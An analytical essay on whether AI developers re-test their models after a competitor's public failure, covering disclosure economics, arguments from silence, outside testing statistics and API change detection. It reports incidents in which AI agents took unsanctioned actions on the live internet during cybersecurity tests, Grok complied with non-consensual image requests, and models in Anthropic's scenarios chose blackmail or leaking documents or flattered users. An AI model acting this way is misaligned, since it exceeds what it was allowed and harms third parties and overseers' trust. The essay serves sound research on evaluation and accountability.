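In its reply of 24 August, Anthropic disclosed follow-up experiments on its three incidents that it had not fully reported, including *resampling* (re-running a model from points in an old transcript). Casar objected that Anthropic gave very little information on the results. Anthropic published some resampling results in its post of 9 September, so legislators knew about the tests before outsiders could read the results. But Anthropic ran the tests because of its own incidents, so they are not evidence that any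 developer re-tested after another developer's failure.

Casar had also asked what the 141,006 runs covered and whether Anthropic could affirm that the three incidents were the only ones. By his account, Anthropic didn't fully answer either question. A week after he complained, it disclosed the fourth incident. An omission is more informative when a company has answered everything else, but Casar said Anthropic had failed to fully answer most of his questions, so these two would not have stood out.

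The public might have learned of Gemini's three breaches several weeks earlier if the lawmakers had also questioned Google. When they wrote on 10 August, they asked OpenAI whether its agents had affected other companies in similar ways. Google had known about the breaches since late July, so if they had asked it the same question, it would have had to disclose them, refuse to answer or lie. A refusal would have been ambiguous, but more useful to outsiders than hearing nothing from Google until 18 September.

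Researchers should also check the claims in legislators' letters. Blumenthal, citing the New York Times, wrote that OpenAI had allowed outside investigators to see data from only one week. Casar gave the period as 26 June to 13 July. MeriTalk reported that METR *primarily* examined 7 to 13 July, which may explain the difference. The investigators could have had access to the longer period but concentrated on the final week.

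### What litigation could produce

A lawsuit can go further than a letter because a court can order a company to hand over documents that it would never publish. An internal log of a re-test would be direct evidence that outsiders otherwise lack. The June subpoena shows how such a record might surface, since OpenAI's files on sycophancy could include unpublished test results. However, the attorneys general's request is not evidence of what those files contain.

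Lawsuits also tend to be about the defendant's own failures. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI, claiming that it "knowingly released an unsafe product and ignored warnings", according to Lyn. To support this claim, the state would want OpenAI's tests of its own model and the warnings its staff gave. Such documents could prove that unpublished tests exist, but not that Anthropic or Google had checked their models for the same problem. Neither company is likely to have to produce its records in a case about ChatGPT.

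A re-test could become evidence against the company that ran it. Suppose that after developer A's model fails, developer B re-tests a model it already sells, finds the same fault and keeps selling it. If a customer is then harmed, the test log would be strong evidence that B knew about the fault. B's lawyers might therefore prefer that staff not write up such tests, or not run them. How often this happens is unknown, but the possibility is a reason not to assume that every re-test leaves a document for a court to find.

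### Why clean re-tests rarely leak

People leak what they think is scandalous, and reporters publish what they think is news. An employee who learns that the company found a dangerous fault and kept selling the model has more reason to contact a journalist than one who learns that it ran 500 tests and found nothing. Plaintiffs likewise quote the documents that help their case.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how large the effect could be. Suppose ten developers re-test after a competitor's failure, and three find the fault while seven find nothing. If a clean result has a 2% chance of leaking and a bad one has a 30% chance, the expected number of leaks is 0.14 for clean results and 0.9 for bad ones. About 87% of leaked results would then be bad, although only three of the ten re-tests found the fault. Anyone who judged the industry by its leaks would think it far less safe than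 it was and conclude that hardly any developers had re-tested.

Official announcements are likely to err in the other direction. If developers announced 20% of clean results and 5% of bad ones, only about 10% of the announced results would be bad. Combining leaks and announcements wouldn't reliably cancel the two errors. In this example, about 41% of the combined results would be bad, but slightly different leak rates would change that figure, and nobody knows the real rates.

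Ten members of the House of Representatives wrote in September that Congress could not rely on "self-selected public reporting" about incidents, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. With re-tests, self-selection works against the developers that behaved well, because if a developer re-tested and found nothing, outsiders will probably hear of it only from the developer itself, in the kind of flattering statement they have most reason to doubt.

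## Tests by outsiders: whether the behaviour changed

Outsiders can also collect their own evidence. When one developer's model fails in public, anyone with access to other developers' models can run the same case on them within days, run it again some months later and compare the failure rates. This doesn't require the developers' help. But it only measures how the models behave, so a researcher still has to infer whether a re-test contributed to any change.

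### Two rounds of requests to Grok

Reuters ran a test close to this design in January 2026. X had announced restrictions on Grok, xAI's chatbot, after it produced large numbers of sexualised images of real people without their consent. Nine reporters then asked Grok to alter photographs of themselves and each other, often warning it that the person had not agreed. According to The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 at the end of the month. Reuters could not determine whether the fall from 82% to 67% came from a change to the model, a change of policy or chance. xAI did not answer questions about what it had changed.

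The reporters also gave the same or nearly the same requests to ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, which refused them all. This was a quick outside check of whether other models shared Grok's fault. It doesn't establish that OpenAI, Google or Meta had checked for themselves. A second round would not have helped, because the models had already refused every request and could not improve on that.

Reuters ran its second batch five days after first asking for comment, so if xAI did fix something, Reuters's questions may have prompted it. Anyone measuring a developer's reaction to a competitor's failure has the same problem. Reporting a dangerous fault promptly matters more than avoiding this influence on the results, but the researcher should at least record the date of first contact.

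### How much of a fall could be chance

Suppose a researcher writes 200 prompts based on developer A's failure and runs them on developer B's model in the week after the news. The model fails on 40 of them, or 20%. Six months later it fails on 16 of 200, or 8%, a fall of 12 percentage points. The standard error indicates how much of this could be chance:

standard error = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

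Here p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates in the two rounds, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of runs. The standard error is about 3.4 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed fall, from about 5 to 19 points. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the fall, though the true improvement could be small or large.

The same formula applied to Reuters' figures gives a fall of 14 points, with an interval from −3 to 32. This fall is bigger than the one in the invented example, but the batches were so small that Grok could even have become slightly worse.

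The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. If the researcher had run only 25 prompts eight times each, and each prompt had given the same outcome every time, the 200 runs would provide no more information than 25, and the interval would be about −7 to 31. Researchers often don't estimate uncertainty at all. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

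Ulurmak and Kurban also want testers to fix the number of attempts in advance. A model that fails on 5% of attempts will fail at least once in ten attempts about 40% of the time, so a tester who makes more attempts in one round than in the other can find a difference even if the model hasn't changed.

If the model never fails, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the failure rate is known exactly, so a different rule is needed. At a true failure rate of p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with seeing no failures. Zero failures in 200 runs are therefore consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.5%. The Independent doesn't give the number of requests that ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused. If it was 55 each,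 any of them might still comply about one time in 18.

By this rule, outsiders would struggle to test for rare faults. Anthropic's July 2026 review found a breach in about one run in 23,500. To rule out a rate that high, an outsider would need about 70,000 runs without a failure, each a long cybersecurity exercise. Repeated outside testing is better suited to faults that a few hundred cheap prompts can reveal, such as flattery or compliance with harmful requests.

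### Other explanations for the result

Even a fall from 20% to 8% does not prove that B re-tested, because B may have released a general upgrade that made its model refuse harmful requests more reliably.

The researcher can check for this with a difference in differences, as with the system cards, by running 200 prompts on an unrelated safety problem in both rounds. If failures on these prompts fell from 30 to 14, a drop of 8 percentage points, only 4 of the original 12 points would be specific to A's failure, with an interval from about −5 to 13, and little evidence of a targeted fix would remain.

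An unchanged failure rate also does not prove that B ignored the problem. B may have run the test, found the 20% rate and accepted the risk, perhaps because another safeguard stops most of these failures before they reach customers. It may have tried to fix the fault and failed. Or it may have fixed the fault within two days, before the researcher's first round, so both rounds measured the repaired model.

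As an invented example, suppose a clear fall has a 50% chance of appearing if B re-tested and a 30% chance if it did not, since upgrades are frequent. A reader who thought a re-test was 50% likely should then raise that to 63% after seeing a fall, or lower it to 42% after seeing none. The test is much better evidence about whether customers are still exposed, which is the more important question for many readers.

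### One name, several systems

The biggest obstacle is that the researcher may not have tested the same system both times. A name like ChatGPT or Grok covers the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its system prompt and the filters that screen requests and answers. The developer can change any of these without changing the name. After X imposed restrictions, Grok's public account stopped producing the flood of images, but Grok still complied with most of the reporters' requests. A researcher who had tested only the public account could have concluded that xAI had fixed the problem.

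Some changes in a model's behaviour are accidental. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) lists three incidents in 2025 in which rogue employees or bad updates altered Grok's system prompt on X. It also cites faults in Anthropic's infrastructure that degraded Claude's answers and went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A second round of tests run in those weeks would partly have measured the faults.

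Testing a dated version of a model through the developer's programming interface (API) avoids some of this. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) found no change in OpenAI's August 2024 version of GPT-4o between June and December 2025. But if OpenAI had corrected a fault in ChatGPT during those months through the system prompt or a filter, tests of the dated version would have missed the correction. Researchers with enough resources should test both the dated version and the app.

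### Detecting an unannounced change

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, devised a way to check from outside whether an API still serves the same model. In their main experiments they used 25 prompts that ask the model to continue a snippet of Wikipedia text, and collected about ten answers to each, up to 50 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). An auditor collects one set of answers at the start and another later. The similarity of two answers to the same prompt is the number of positions at which they have the same token. With S as the average similarity, the distance between the two sets is:

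distance = S(old, old) + S(new, new) − 2 × S(old, new)

If the model has not changed, the new answers resemble the old ones about as much as the old ones resemble each other, and the distance between the two sets is close to zero. To judge whether a larger distance could be due to chance, the auditor can pool the two sets, split the pool at random many times and count how often the distance is at least as large. If fewer than 5% of the splits produce such a distance, the auditor concludes that the model has changed.

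In simulations, the test caught a typical alteration, such as compressing the weights to save money, about 77% of the time. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than $1. They also found that further training on computer code changed a model's continuations of Wikipedia text enough for the test to detect. A researcher can therefore notice that B has retrained its model without knowing what B was trying to fix.

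Later methods are cheaper and more sensitive. Some APIs report the probabilities the model gave its top choices for each token. In a 2025 study, Chauvin and colleagues used these probabilities to look for changes, sending the letter "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 endpoints (access points to a model) run by ten providers. They flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models whose weights are public, and none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. In laboratory tests, they could detect a single step of further training. But only 23% of the endpoints they reached through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, reported these probabilities.

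The 2026 method by Chauvin and colleagues needs only the text of the model's answers. It looks for prompts where two first tokens are almost equally likely, because a tiny change to the model then shifts its output toward one of them. They say it costs a thirtieth as much as earlier text-only methods.

None of these methods identifies the cause of a change. When the 2025 team asked providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sends an endpoint 800 short requests every few hours and accumulates the evidence over time. In December 2025 it flagged a change at the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. A researcher looking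 for a safety fix could easily have mistaken this hardware change for one.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied Gao's test to companies that resell access to well-known models, warns that passing the test does not certify a service as faithful, because the test covers only the prompts sampled. If B had added a filter that blocks only requests resembling A's failure, continuations of Wikipedia text would look the same as before. The researcher should therefore include some prompts close to the failure. They should also buy access directly from the developer, because the paper found that one reseller's GPT-5 gave answers statistically different from the official model's.

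Combining the two kinds of test narrows down the explanations.

| | API appears to have changed | No change detected in the API |
|---|---|---|
| Failures fell | A targeted fix or a general upgrade | Chance, a narrow filter, or a change too small to detect |
| Failures did not fall | New hardware, an unrelated update, or a fix that did not work | Probably the same model, which B may have tested and left alone, or never tested |

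### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

A published test of several developers' models could serve as the first round of a before-and-after comparison. In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own internal safety tests on each other's public models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of its external safeguards so that the other could test the underlying models.

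In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) reported that no model was egregiously misaligned, but that all behaved worryingly in some simulated situations. OpenAI's o3 did as well as Anthropic's own models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests, and every model except o3 showed some sycophancy. OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models were good at putting the developer's instructions ahead of a user's, but worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting attempts to talk them out of their safeguards. The Claude models also often declined to answer on tests of factual accuracy.

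Neither company gave a competitor's failure as its reason. They presented the exercise as a way to find blind spots in their own testing.

Both developers described later improvements. OpenAI said that GPT-5, which it had launched in early August, before the results came out on the 27th, had improved on sycophancy and misuse. GPT-5 was a new model, so the claim doesn't cover the four that Anthropic had tested. Anthropic reported that a newer model, Claude Opus 4.1, showed significant progress on misuse and moderate progress on sycophancy compared with Opus 4. It added that recent changes to its system prompts should reduce sycophancy for many users. Those changes could have helped people using models already released. But Anthropic's published system prompts are for its apps, and OpenAI had tested Claude through the API, so repeating OpenAI's tests in the same way would probably have missed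 any improvement.

Comparisons between the two companies' models are less reliable than repeated tests of one model would be. OpenAI warned that some of its prompts came from people searching for weaknesses in particular models, and that replaying them on other models would not reveal those models' own weaknesses. Bowman and colleagues used test software built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with the software's tools in about 6% of transcripts. In a before-and-after comparison of one model, such a handicap would affect both rounds and largely cancel out.

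### Anthropic's harmful-choice scenarios

Anthropic's 2025 study of "agentic misalignment" put models from several developers through the same fictional scenarios, in which a model could choose to do harm, such as blackmail or leaking confidential documents, without anyone telling it to. Bowman and colleagues write that Anthropic had designed the scenarios around Claude's known problems. GPT-4.1 made harmful choices about as often as Anthropic's Sonnet models, and GPT-4o about as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5. Anthropic had to modify the scenarios for o3 and o4-mini, so their rates aren't comparable with those of the other models.

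Of the three tests, this study comes closest to one prompted by a peer's failure. Anthropic started from faults in its own model and checked whether other developers' models had them too, as those developers would have done in a re-test. The results gave each of them a specific reason to look further. OpenAI replied to the findings in general terms in its August 2025 report, saying that it tracked deception and self-preservation closely and planned to publish more research. It did not report running the scenarios again. It is not known what the other developers did.

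Bowman and colleagues think such scenarios are best used to prove that a behaviour can occur, partly because a model that avoided the intended harm often did something else wrong. If a later round finds less blackmail than this study did, the model may therefore have switched to a different kind of misconduct. Anthropic has also been releasing its test materials, so developers can train against the published scenarios, deliberately or by accident. A researcher repeating the test should add new, unpublished scenarios.

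### The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs

On 28 July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had been acting against real people and organisations since 25 July. The test compared two *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that an agent must break into, using 122 runs across seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* states that agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the rest in a single run. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

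AISI describes the evaluation as routine, and its purpose was to compare the ranges. The unsanctioned actions began four days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, so the dates alone might suggest that AISI was checking for the same fault. AISI had also deliberately left internet access open and switched off the developers' filters, so the agents had not escaped from anything.

The other five models had no reported incidents, but they had only 44 runs between them, or about nine each. By the 3/n rule, a model with nine clean runs could still have a true incident rate of up to about a third (28% if calculated exactly). The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left public messages, accounts and other material that later agents found and used. Some of the later incidents might not have happened without the earlier ones. The 10 affected runs show that the behaviour is possible,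 but they are a poor basis for estimating how often it happens.

Repeating this test would also be difficult. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to treat the task as impossible within its scope, although it was possible. AISI is now adding checks for such mistakes, restricting internet access and introducing live monitoring. These sensible changes could sharply reduce the number of incidents in the next round even if Anthropic and OpenAI had done nothing. To measure a change in the models, AISI would have to run both the old and new versions under the new conditions.

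On 4 August, OpenAI disclosed an incident in AISI's tests, almost certainly this one. AISI says it is investigating further with both developers and auditing its own past evaluations for similar behaviour. It is not established whether either developer has since run the same task on its own models.

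## How to read silence

Researchers who go through a developer's system cards, changelogs, staff statements and press coverage usually find no sign that it checked its own model after a competitor's failed. *Silence* means that a stated search, up to a stated date, found no public statement on whether the developer re-tested. Whether it is reasonable to infer from silence that there was no re-test depends mainly on how likely the developer would have been to announce one.

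### The argument from silence

Historians call this kind of inference an argument from silence. No source mentions an event, so they conclude that it probably didn't happen. The argument is strong only if someone would probably have recorded the event, the record would probably have survived, and historians would probably have found it by now. If any of these is unlikely, a missing record is very weak evidence.

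*The Curious Silence of the Dog and Paul of Tarsus* (Duncan, 2012) examines two well-known cases of silence. In "Silver Blaze", Sherlock Holmes notices that a dog did not bark on the night a racehorse vanished, and infers that the dog knew the visitor. This is a good argument because a stable dog would very probably have barked at a stranger, and people were sleeping near enough to hear it. The other case is the apostle Paul, whose letters contain few biographical details about Jesus. Paul was not writing a biography, so it is much harder to say which details he would have included if he had known them.

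A developer's silence is usually weak evidence that it didn't re-test, because a re-test of an old model that finds no problem has no obvious place in a system card or a changelog.

Archaeologists argue from missing evidence more confidently than most researchers, often with good reason. In the early 1930s Judith Marquet-Krause excavated Et-Tell, which scholars generally took to be the biblical city of Ai. She found remains from earlier and later periods but almost nothing from the Middle or Late Bronze Age. This convinced many scholars that the conquest of Ai described in the Book of Joshua had not happened, and a larger excavation thirty years later confirmed the gap. The inference was reasonable because people who live in a town for a generation leave broken pottery all over it, pottery lasts, and a careful excavation finds it. Gaps in the fossil record are much less reliable evidence.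 Coelacanths, an ancient group of fish, disappear from the record 66 million years ago, and scientists thought them extinct until living ones were found in the twentieth century.

A short formula captures the difference. Let p be the chance that an event leaves a trace that still exists, and α the chance that a search finds the trace if there is one. If nothing else could leave a misleading trace, silence is certain when the event did not happen, and has probability 1 − αp when it did. The likelihood ratio, which compares those two probabilities, is then:

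likelihood ratio of silence = 1 − αp

The table applies this to four kinds of search, using invented but plausible inputs. The last column shows the updated probability that the event took place, starting from 50%.

| What the search is for | Leaves a trace (p) | Search finds it (α) | Likelihood ratio | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rare fossil species | 1 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 47% |
| A settlement, by walking over the site | 1 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 44% |
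| A settlement, by excavating the site | 1 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 17% |
| A re-test that nobody had to announce | 0.35 | 0.9 | 0.69 | 41% |

An archaeologist who finds nothing on the surface can excavate, which raises α and makes a second failure to find anything far more informative. This doesn't work for re-tests, mainly because most of them probably leave no public trace. Even a perfect search that found nothing would lower the belief only from 41% to 39%. Nomads pose a similar problem because they carry little and stay briefly. Archaeologists sometimes find no sites even in areas where written sources say nomads lived.

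Where a researcher has looked also matters. Archaeologists long believed that people first reached the Americas about 13,500 years ago, partly because so many sites contained nothing older, but finds at other sites have since strongly challenged that date. Similarly, if a changelog mentions no re-test, the developer may still have reported one elsewhere. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic announced its review of past tests in a post, not a changelog.

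### A worked example

The formula treats all re-tests alike, but a developer's chance of staying silent may depend on what it found. Suppose that before searching, a reader gives a 40% chance to no re-test, 45% to a clean re-test and 15% to a re-test that found a fault. A developer that ran no re-test has nothing to announce, so its chance of silence is 100%. Suppose the chance is 70% after a clean re-test and 50% after one that found a fault. The last figure is lower because the developer may have to explain a fix or warn customers, and staff are more likely to leak a fault than a clean result.

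| Possibility | Before the search | Chance of silence | Product | After silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No re-test | 0.40 | 1.0 | 0.400 | 0.51 |
| Clean re-test | 0.45 | 0.7 | 0.315 | 0.40 |
| Re-test that found a fault | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.09 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.790 | 1.00 |

Each product is the prior probability times the chance of silence, and dividing it by the sum of the products gives the updated probability. Silence lowers the probability of a re-test from 0.60 to about 0.49, which is close to even.

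All six inputs are illustrative. The least certain is probably the 0.7 for a clean re-test, because there is no list of clean re-tests to show how many developers announce them. The probability of a re-test after silence would be 0.56 if that input were 0.95, and 0.34 if it were 0.3. Two careful readers could choose these values, and neither could prove the other wrong. Archaeologists are better placed because they can check how much pottery other excavated towns have yielded.

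The result is very different if developers must announce their re-tests, whatever they find. Suppose 95% of those who re-test comply. The chance of silence after a re-test is then 0.05, and the probability of a re-test given silence is 0.03 / (0.40 + 0.03), or about 0.07. Silence, which was hardly informative before, is now good evidence that no re-test took place. Compliance matters as much as the rule. If only 60% of those who re-tested complied, the probability would be 0.24 / 0.64, or about 0.38.

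Customers may care less about whether the developer re-tested than about whether the model has the fault. In the example, a quarter of re-tests find it (0.15 out of 0.60). If the tests are accurate and untested models are just as likely to be faulty, the chance of a fault is 25% before the search and about 22% after silence. It falls only because, under the example's assumptions, a developer that finds a fault is less likely to keep quiet. So silence in this example is no reason to think the model is worse than it seemed, but it shouldn't reassure customers either.

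### Why silence might be bad news

Economists have an argument for treating silence much more harshly. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) consider sellers who know how good their product is and can prove it at no cost. In theory, nearly every seller will reveal its product's quality, because buyers will assume the worst of any that doesn't.

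Suppose quality runs from 1 to 5, all five levels are equally common, and buyers pay what they expect the quality to be. If every seller stays silent, buyers expect the average, 3, so sellers of quality 4 and 5 do better by disclosing. Buyers then know that a silent seller has quality 1, 2 or 3 and expect an average of 2, so sellers of quality 3 have a reason to disclose. The average among the silent falls to 1.5, and sellers of quality 2 disclose as well. Only sellers of quality 1 stay silent, so buyers can infer their quality. Economists call this process unravelling.

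Silence after a competitor's failure implies a bad re-test result only under several conditions, which re-tests rarely meet. If they were met, the developer with the lowest failure rate would publish soon after the failure, the next best would follow so that customers did not mistake it for the worst, and so on. Customers could then safely assume that any developer still silent had found a serious fault.

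Inferring bad news from silence requires disclosure to be free, or nearly so. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Verrecchia, 1983) showed that when it isn't, some sellers with reasonably good news stay silent. Suppose disclosure costs the seller 1.2 in the example above. Sellers of quality 4 and 5 still gain by disclosing. A seller of quality 3 would be left with 1.8 after disclosing but would get 2 by staying silent with the two below it, so silence now covers mediocre products as well as bad ones.

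Publishing a re-test has drawbacks for the developer. It could reveal how the developer's safeguards work or provide evidence for a later lawsuit. It also links the developer to a competitor's scandal, perhaps in the minds of customers who had not connected the two. A developer whose result was merely acceptable may therefore decide not to publish.

Buyers also have to know that the seller has the information. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, considered firms that may have nothing to disclose and cannot prove it. Suppose half the sellers in the example don't know their own quality, which is 3 on average, and buyers can't tell which ones. Informed sellers of quality 1 and 2 can now stay silent too, and buyers expect a silent seller to have a quality of about 2.6. That is only slightly below average, so buyers have little reason to be suspicious of silence.

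Dye's explanation fits re-tests best, because outsiders usually don't know whether the developer ran one. But a developer can choose whether to look for a fault, while the firms in Dye's explanation don't choose whether they receive the information. A developer has less reason to look if customers treat one that never looked almost as well as one with an average result.

Once outsiders learn that a developer ran a test, it can no longer seem uninformed. Google put itself in this position when it told the Midas Project about its further tests of Gemini. By Dye's reasoning, if Google still doesn't publish the results, its silence should count against it more than before, though it may not count for much, because publishing could still have drawbacks. Establishing that a test happened therefore helps researchers interpret later silence, even if they can't learn the result.

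The theory also depends on buyers being able to verify what a seller discloses. A customer can't easily verify a sentence in a blog post about a private test. A developer with an excellent result may therefore gain little by publishing it, because a careless competitor could make the same claim with almost no effort. This gives developers another reason to keep good results private, though a weaker one if the statement is detailed enough to check later.

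### How people interpret a blank

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the theory in a laboratory, under conditions that ought to favour it. One participant, the sender, saw a number from 1 to 5 and could either report it truthfully or say nothing. Another, the receiver, then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, while senders earned more when the guess was high. Reporting was free, lying was impossible and every receiver knew that the sender had seen a number. If the theory is right, a receiver who gets no report should guess 1.

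Senders disclosed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones, so unravelling was incomplete. How much a sender withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to respond, and those expectations were accurate on average. Receivers' guesses and stated beliefs suggest that, without repeated feedback, many were not sceptical enough about withheld numbers, as senders had expected.

Readers of AI developers' documents get very little feedback of this kind. They rarely learn the truth behind a developer's silence, so they have little chance to discover that their guesses were too generous. A column on VoxEU, an economics website, concludes that policymakers should help customers "understand the sound of silence".

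But it would be a mistake to copy the ideal receiver and assume the worst of every silent developer. Receivers in the experiment knew that the sender had a number. If half the senders had seen no number and had been unable to say so, a guess of 1 would have been far too low. The results are a good reason to distrust silence from a developer known to have run a test, but a much weaker one when the developer may never have tested.

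### What developers disclosed when asked

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual project begun in 2023, offers some evidence from real companies. It scores AI developers on 100 indicators, such as whether a company discloses how much computing power it used to train its main model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) presents the third edition and compares it with the earlier two.

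In 2023 the Foundation Model Transparency Index scored ten companies using only public information, and the average was 37 out of 100. In 2024 it scored the 14 companies that submitted reports on request, and the average rose to 58. The reports disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators per company. Every company assessed in both years disclosed something new. For three of them (AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer), the new disclosures earned roughly half of their points.

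A reader in 2023 who took missing information to mean that the company had no answer would therefore have been wrong many times. A company with the average score in 2023 left 63 indicators unsatisfied, and 16.6 is about a quarter of that, though the comparison is very rough because the two editions did not cover the same companies. Some of what emerged was harmless. Several companies, for example, clarified that they used no human labour to create training data, so their earlier silence was about a question that did not apply to them.

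The average then fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the drop is not a reliable measure of growing secrecy because the team also rewrote many of the indicators and scored several companies for the first time, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. The team also had to gather the information itself for six companies that had not submitted reports. Mistral was one of them, and its missing report may explain part of its 37-point fall.

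New entrants don't explain the whole decline, because some companies from the 2024 edition also did worse. Meta lost 29 points, OpenAI 14, Google 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2. Wan and colleagues also identify companies that stopped disclosing information they had disclosed before. AI21 Labs published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, although it still scored well above average. A reader who saw only the 2025 edition could easily conclude that the company had never measured them.

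None of this can be used to estimate how many re-tests developers keep private. None of the 100 indicators covers whether a developer checked a released model after a competitor's model failed. The indicator on evaluating risks covers tests before release. The indicators on changelogs and security incidents are more relevant, but a developer could satisfy both without mentioning a re-test, and could in principle score 100 without running one. The 16.6 figure also comes from companies that agreed to take part and could choose what to reveal. Those that declined may be withholding more information, or different information.

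The subject matter differs too. Every developer has trained its model on some amount of data with some amount of computing power, so those figures exist even if nobody publishes them, whereas a re-test may never have been done. The index is better evidence that asking a company directly, and giving it time to answer, can produce information that no search of public documents would have found.

### Rules for recording missing evidence

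Researchers can avoid most mistakes about silence through careful wording. "No public evidence found that Meta re-tested" describes the result of a search, so it remains true even if Meta later publishes a test from that period. A search of public documents can rarely establish that "Meta did not re-test", because that is a claim about what happened inside the company. The stronger wording is appropriate when the developer itself says so, as OpenAI did in its GPT-5 system card for the "pro" setting.

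A dataset needs separate entries for situations that a blank cell would run together.

| Entry | When to use it |
|---|---|
| Re-test disclosed | The developer describes a test of its own model and links it to the peer failure |
| Stated not run | The developer says that it did not run the test |
| Not established | There are relevant statements, but they don't settle the question |
| No public evidence found | A logged search up to a stated date found nothing relevant |
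| Not coded | Nobody has searched yet |

It is easy to mistake an incomplete search for a developer's silence, and the error is serious. If a researcher has read everything Anthropic published but only glanced at Mistral's site, an empty table cell for each would make the companies look equally silent.

"No public evidence found" is only as reliable as the search behind it, so the researcher should log the places searched, the search terms, the languages and the date, and save copies of the pages. The search terms should describe the fault as well as name the competitor. A search for "OpenAI" or "Hugging Face" could have missed the "recent incident disclosures" in Anthropic's system card of 1 September 2026. The log should also include gaps in the search, such as a page that would not load or an archive that stopped in June. A complete entry might read: "No public evidence found by 10 August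 2026 that Google re-tested Gemini after 21 July. Searched model cards, API release notes, company blogs and English-language news; did not search court records."

Silence becomes more informative with time, so the researcher should search on several dates. Silence after three days means almost nothing, because even Anthropic, which reviewed its records unusually quickly in July 2026, published nine days after OpenAI's disclosure. Searches at 30, 90 and 180 days would show when each developer spoke, and fixing those dates in advance would stop the researcher from choosing an end date that suits the argument.

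Asking the company directly takes little effort, and it makes continued silence more informative. In the worked example, a researcher might email the silent developer to ask whether it re-tested, and on what date and version. Assume, again with invented numbers, that 60% of developers with a clean result would confirm it, 15% of those that found a fault would admit to the test, and 10% of those that ran no test would say so. If no answer comes, the probability of a re-test falls from 49% to about 35%, while the probability that the developer tested and found a fault rises slightly, from 9% to 12%. The unanswered email changes the estimate more than the whole search of public documents did, because a developer with a clean result had an easy opportunity to mention it.

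The record of the exchange should include the exact question, the date, the deadline and the full reply. A reply such as "we take safety seriously and test our models continuously" belongs under "Not established". It also helps to know how the company usually treats such questions. If it ignores every enquiry, the researcher can infer very little from another unanswered email.

### Reporting a range

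When several developers are silent, a single percentage is often misleading. Suppose 3 of 10 developers have disclosed a re-test and a search finds nothing from the other 7. Anywhere from none to all of those 7 may have re-tested, so if the 3 disclosures are genuine, the true share is between 30% and 100%. Narrowing that range would require further assumptions. Reporting that 30% re-tested would be wrong because it counts every silent developer as a "no".

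Economists call this approach partial identification. Unlike a confidence interval, the range wouldn't necessarily narrow with a larger sample. If 30 of 100 developers had disclosed a re-test and the rest were silent, the bounds would be the same. Only information about the silent developers can narrow the range. If two of the seven silent developers in the smaller sample stated that they had not re-tested, the range would become 30% to 80%.

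Assumptions can also narrow the range, provided that the researcher states them. A researcher might assume that each silent developer was at most 50% likely to have re-tested. On average, at most 3.5 of the seven would then have re-tested, and the upper bound would fall to 65%. A reader who finds the assumption too strong can go back to the wider range. Stating the assumption is more honest than averaging it into a single estimate, where the reader would have trouble finding it.

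The same method applies to results. If one of the three developers that disclosed a re-test reported a fault and the other two reported clean results, the share of all ten with the fault is between 10% and 80%, provided the two clean results are right. That range is too wide to help anyone choose a model, but it shows why one fault in three disclosed tests doesn't establish that a third of all developers have the fault.

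### Google's seven weeks

Google's silence about Gemini's breaches, from late July to 18 September 2026, is a useful check on these rules because it ended.

A researcher following the rules on 10 August would have written that there was no public evidence that Google had re-tested Gemini or reviewed its past test runs. That entry remained correct after the September news. It would have been false to write that Gemini was not affected. The claim that Google did not check its own models still can't be verified, because Google confirmed only that it had heard from its supplier. Google's situation during those seven weeks could have matched any row of the worked example.

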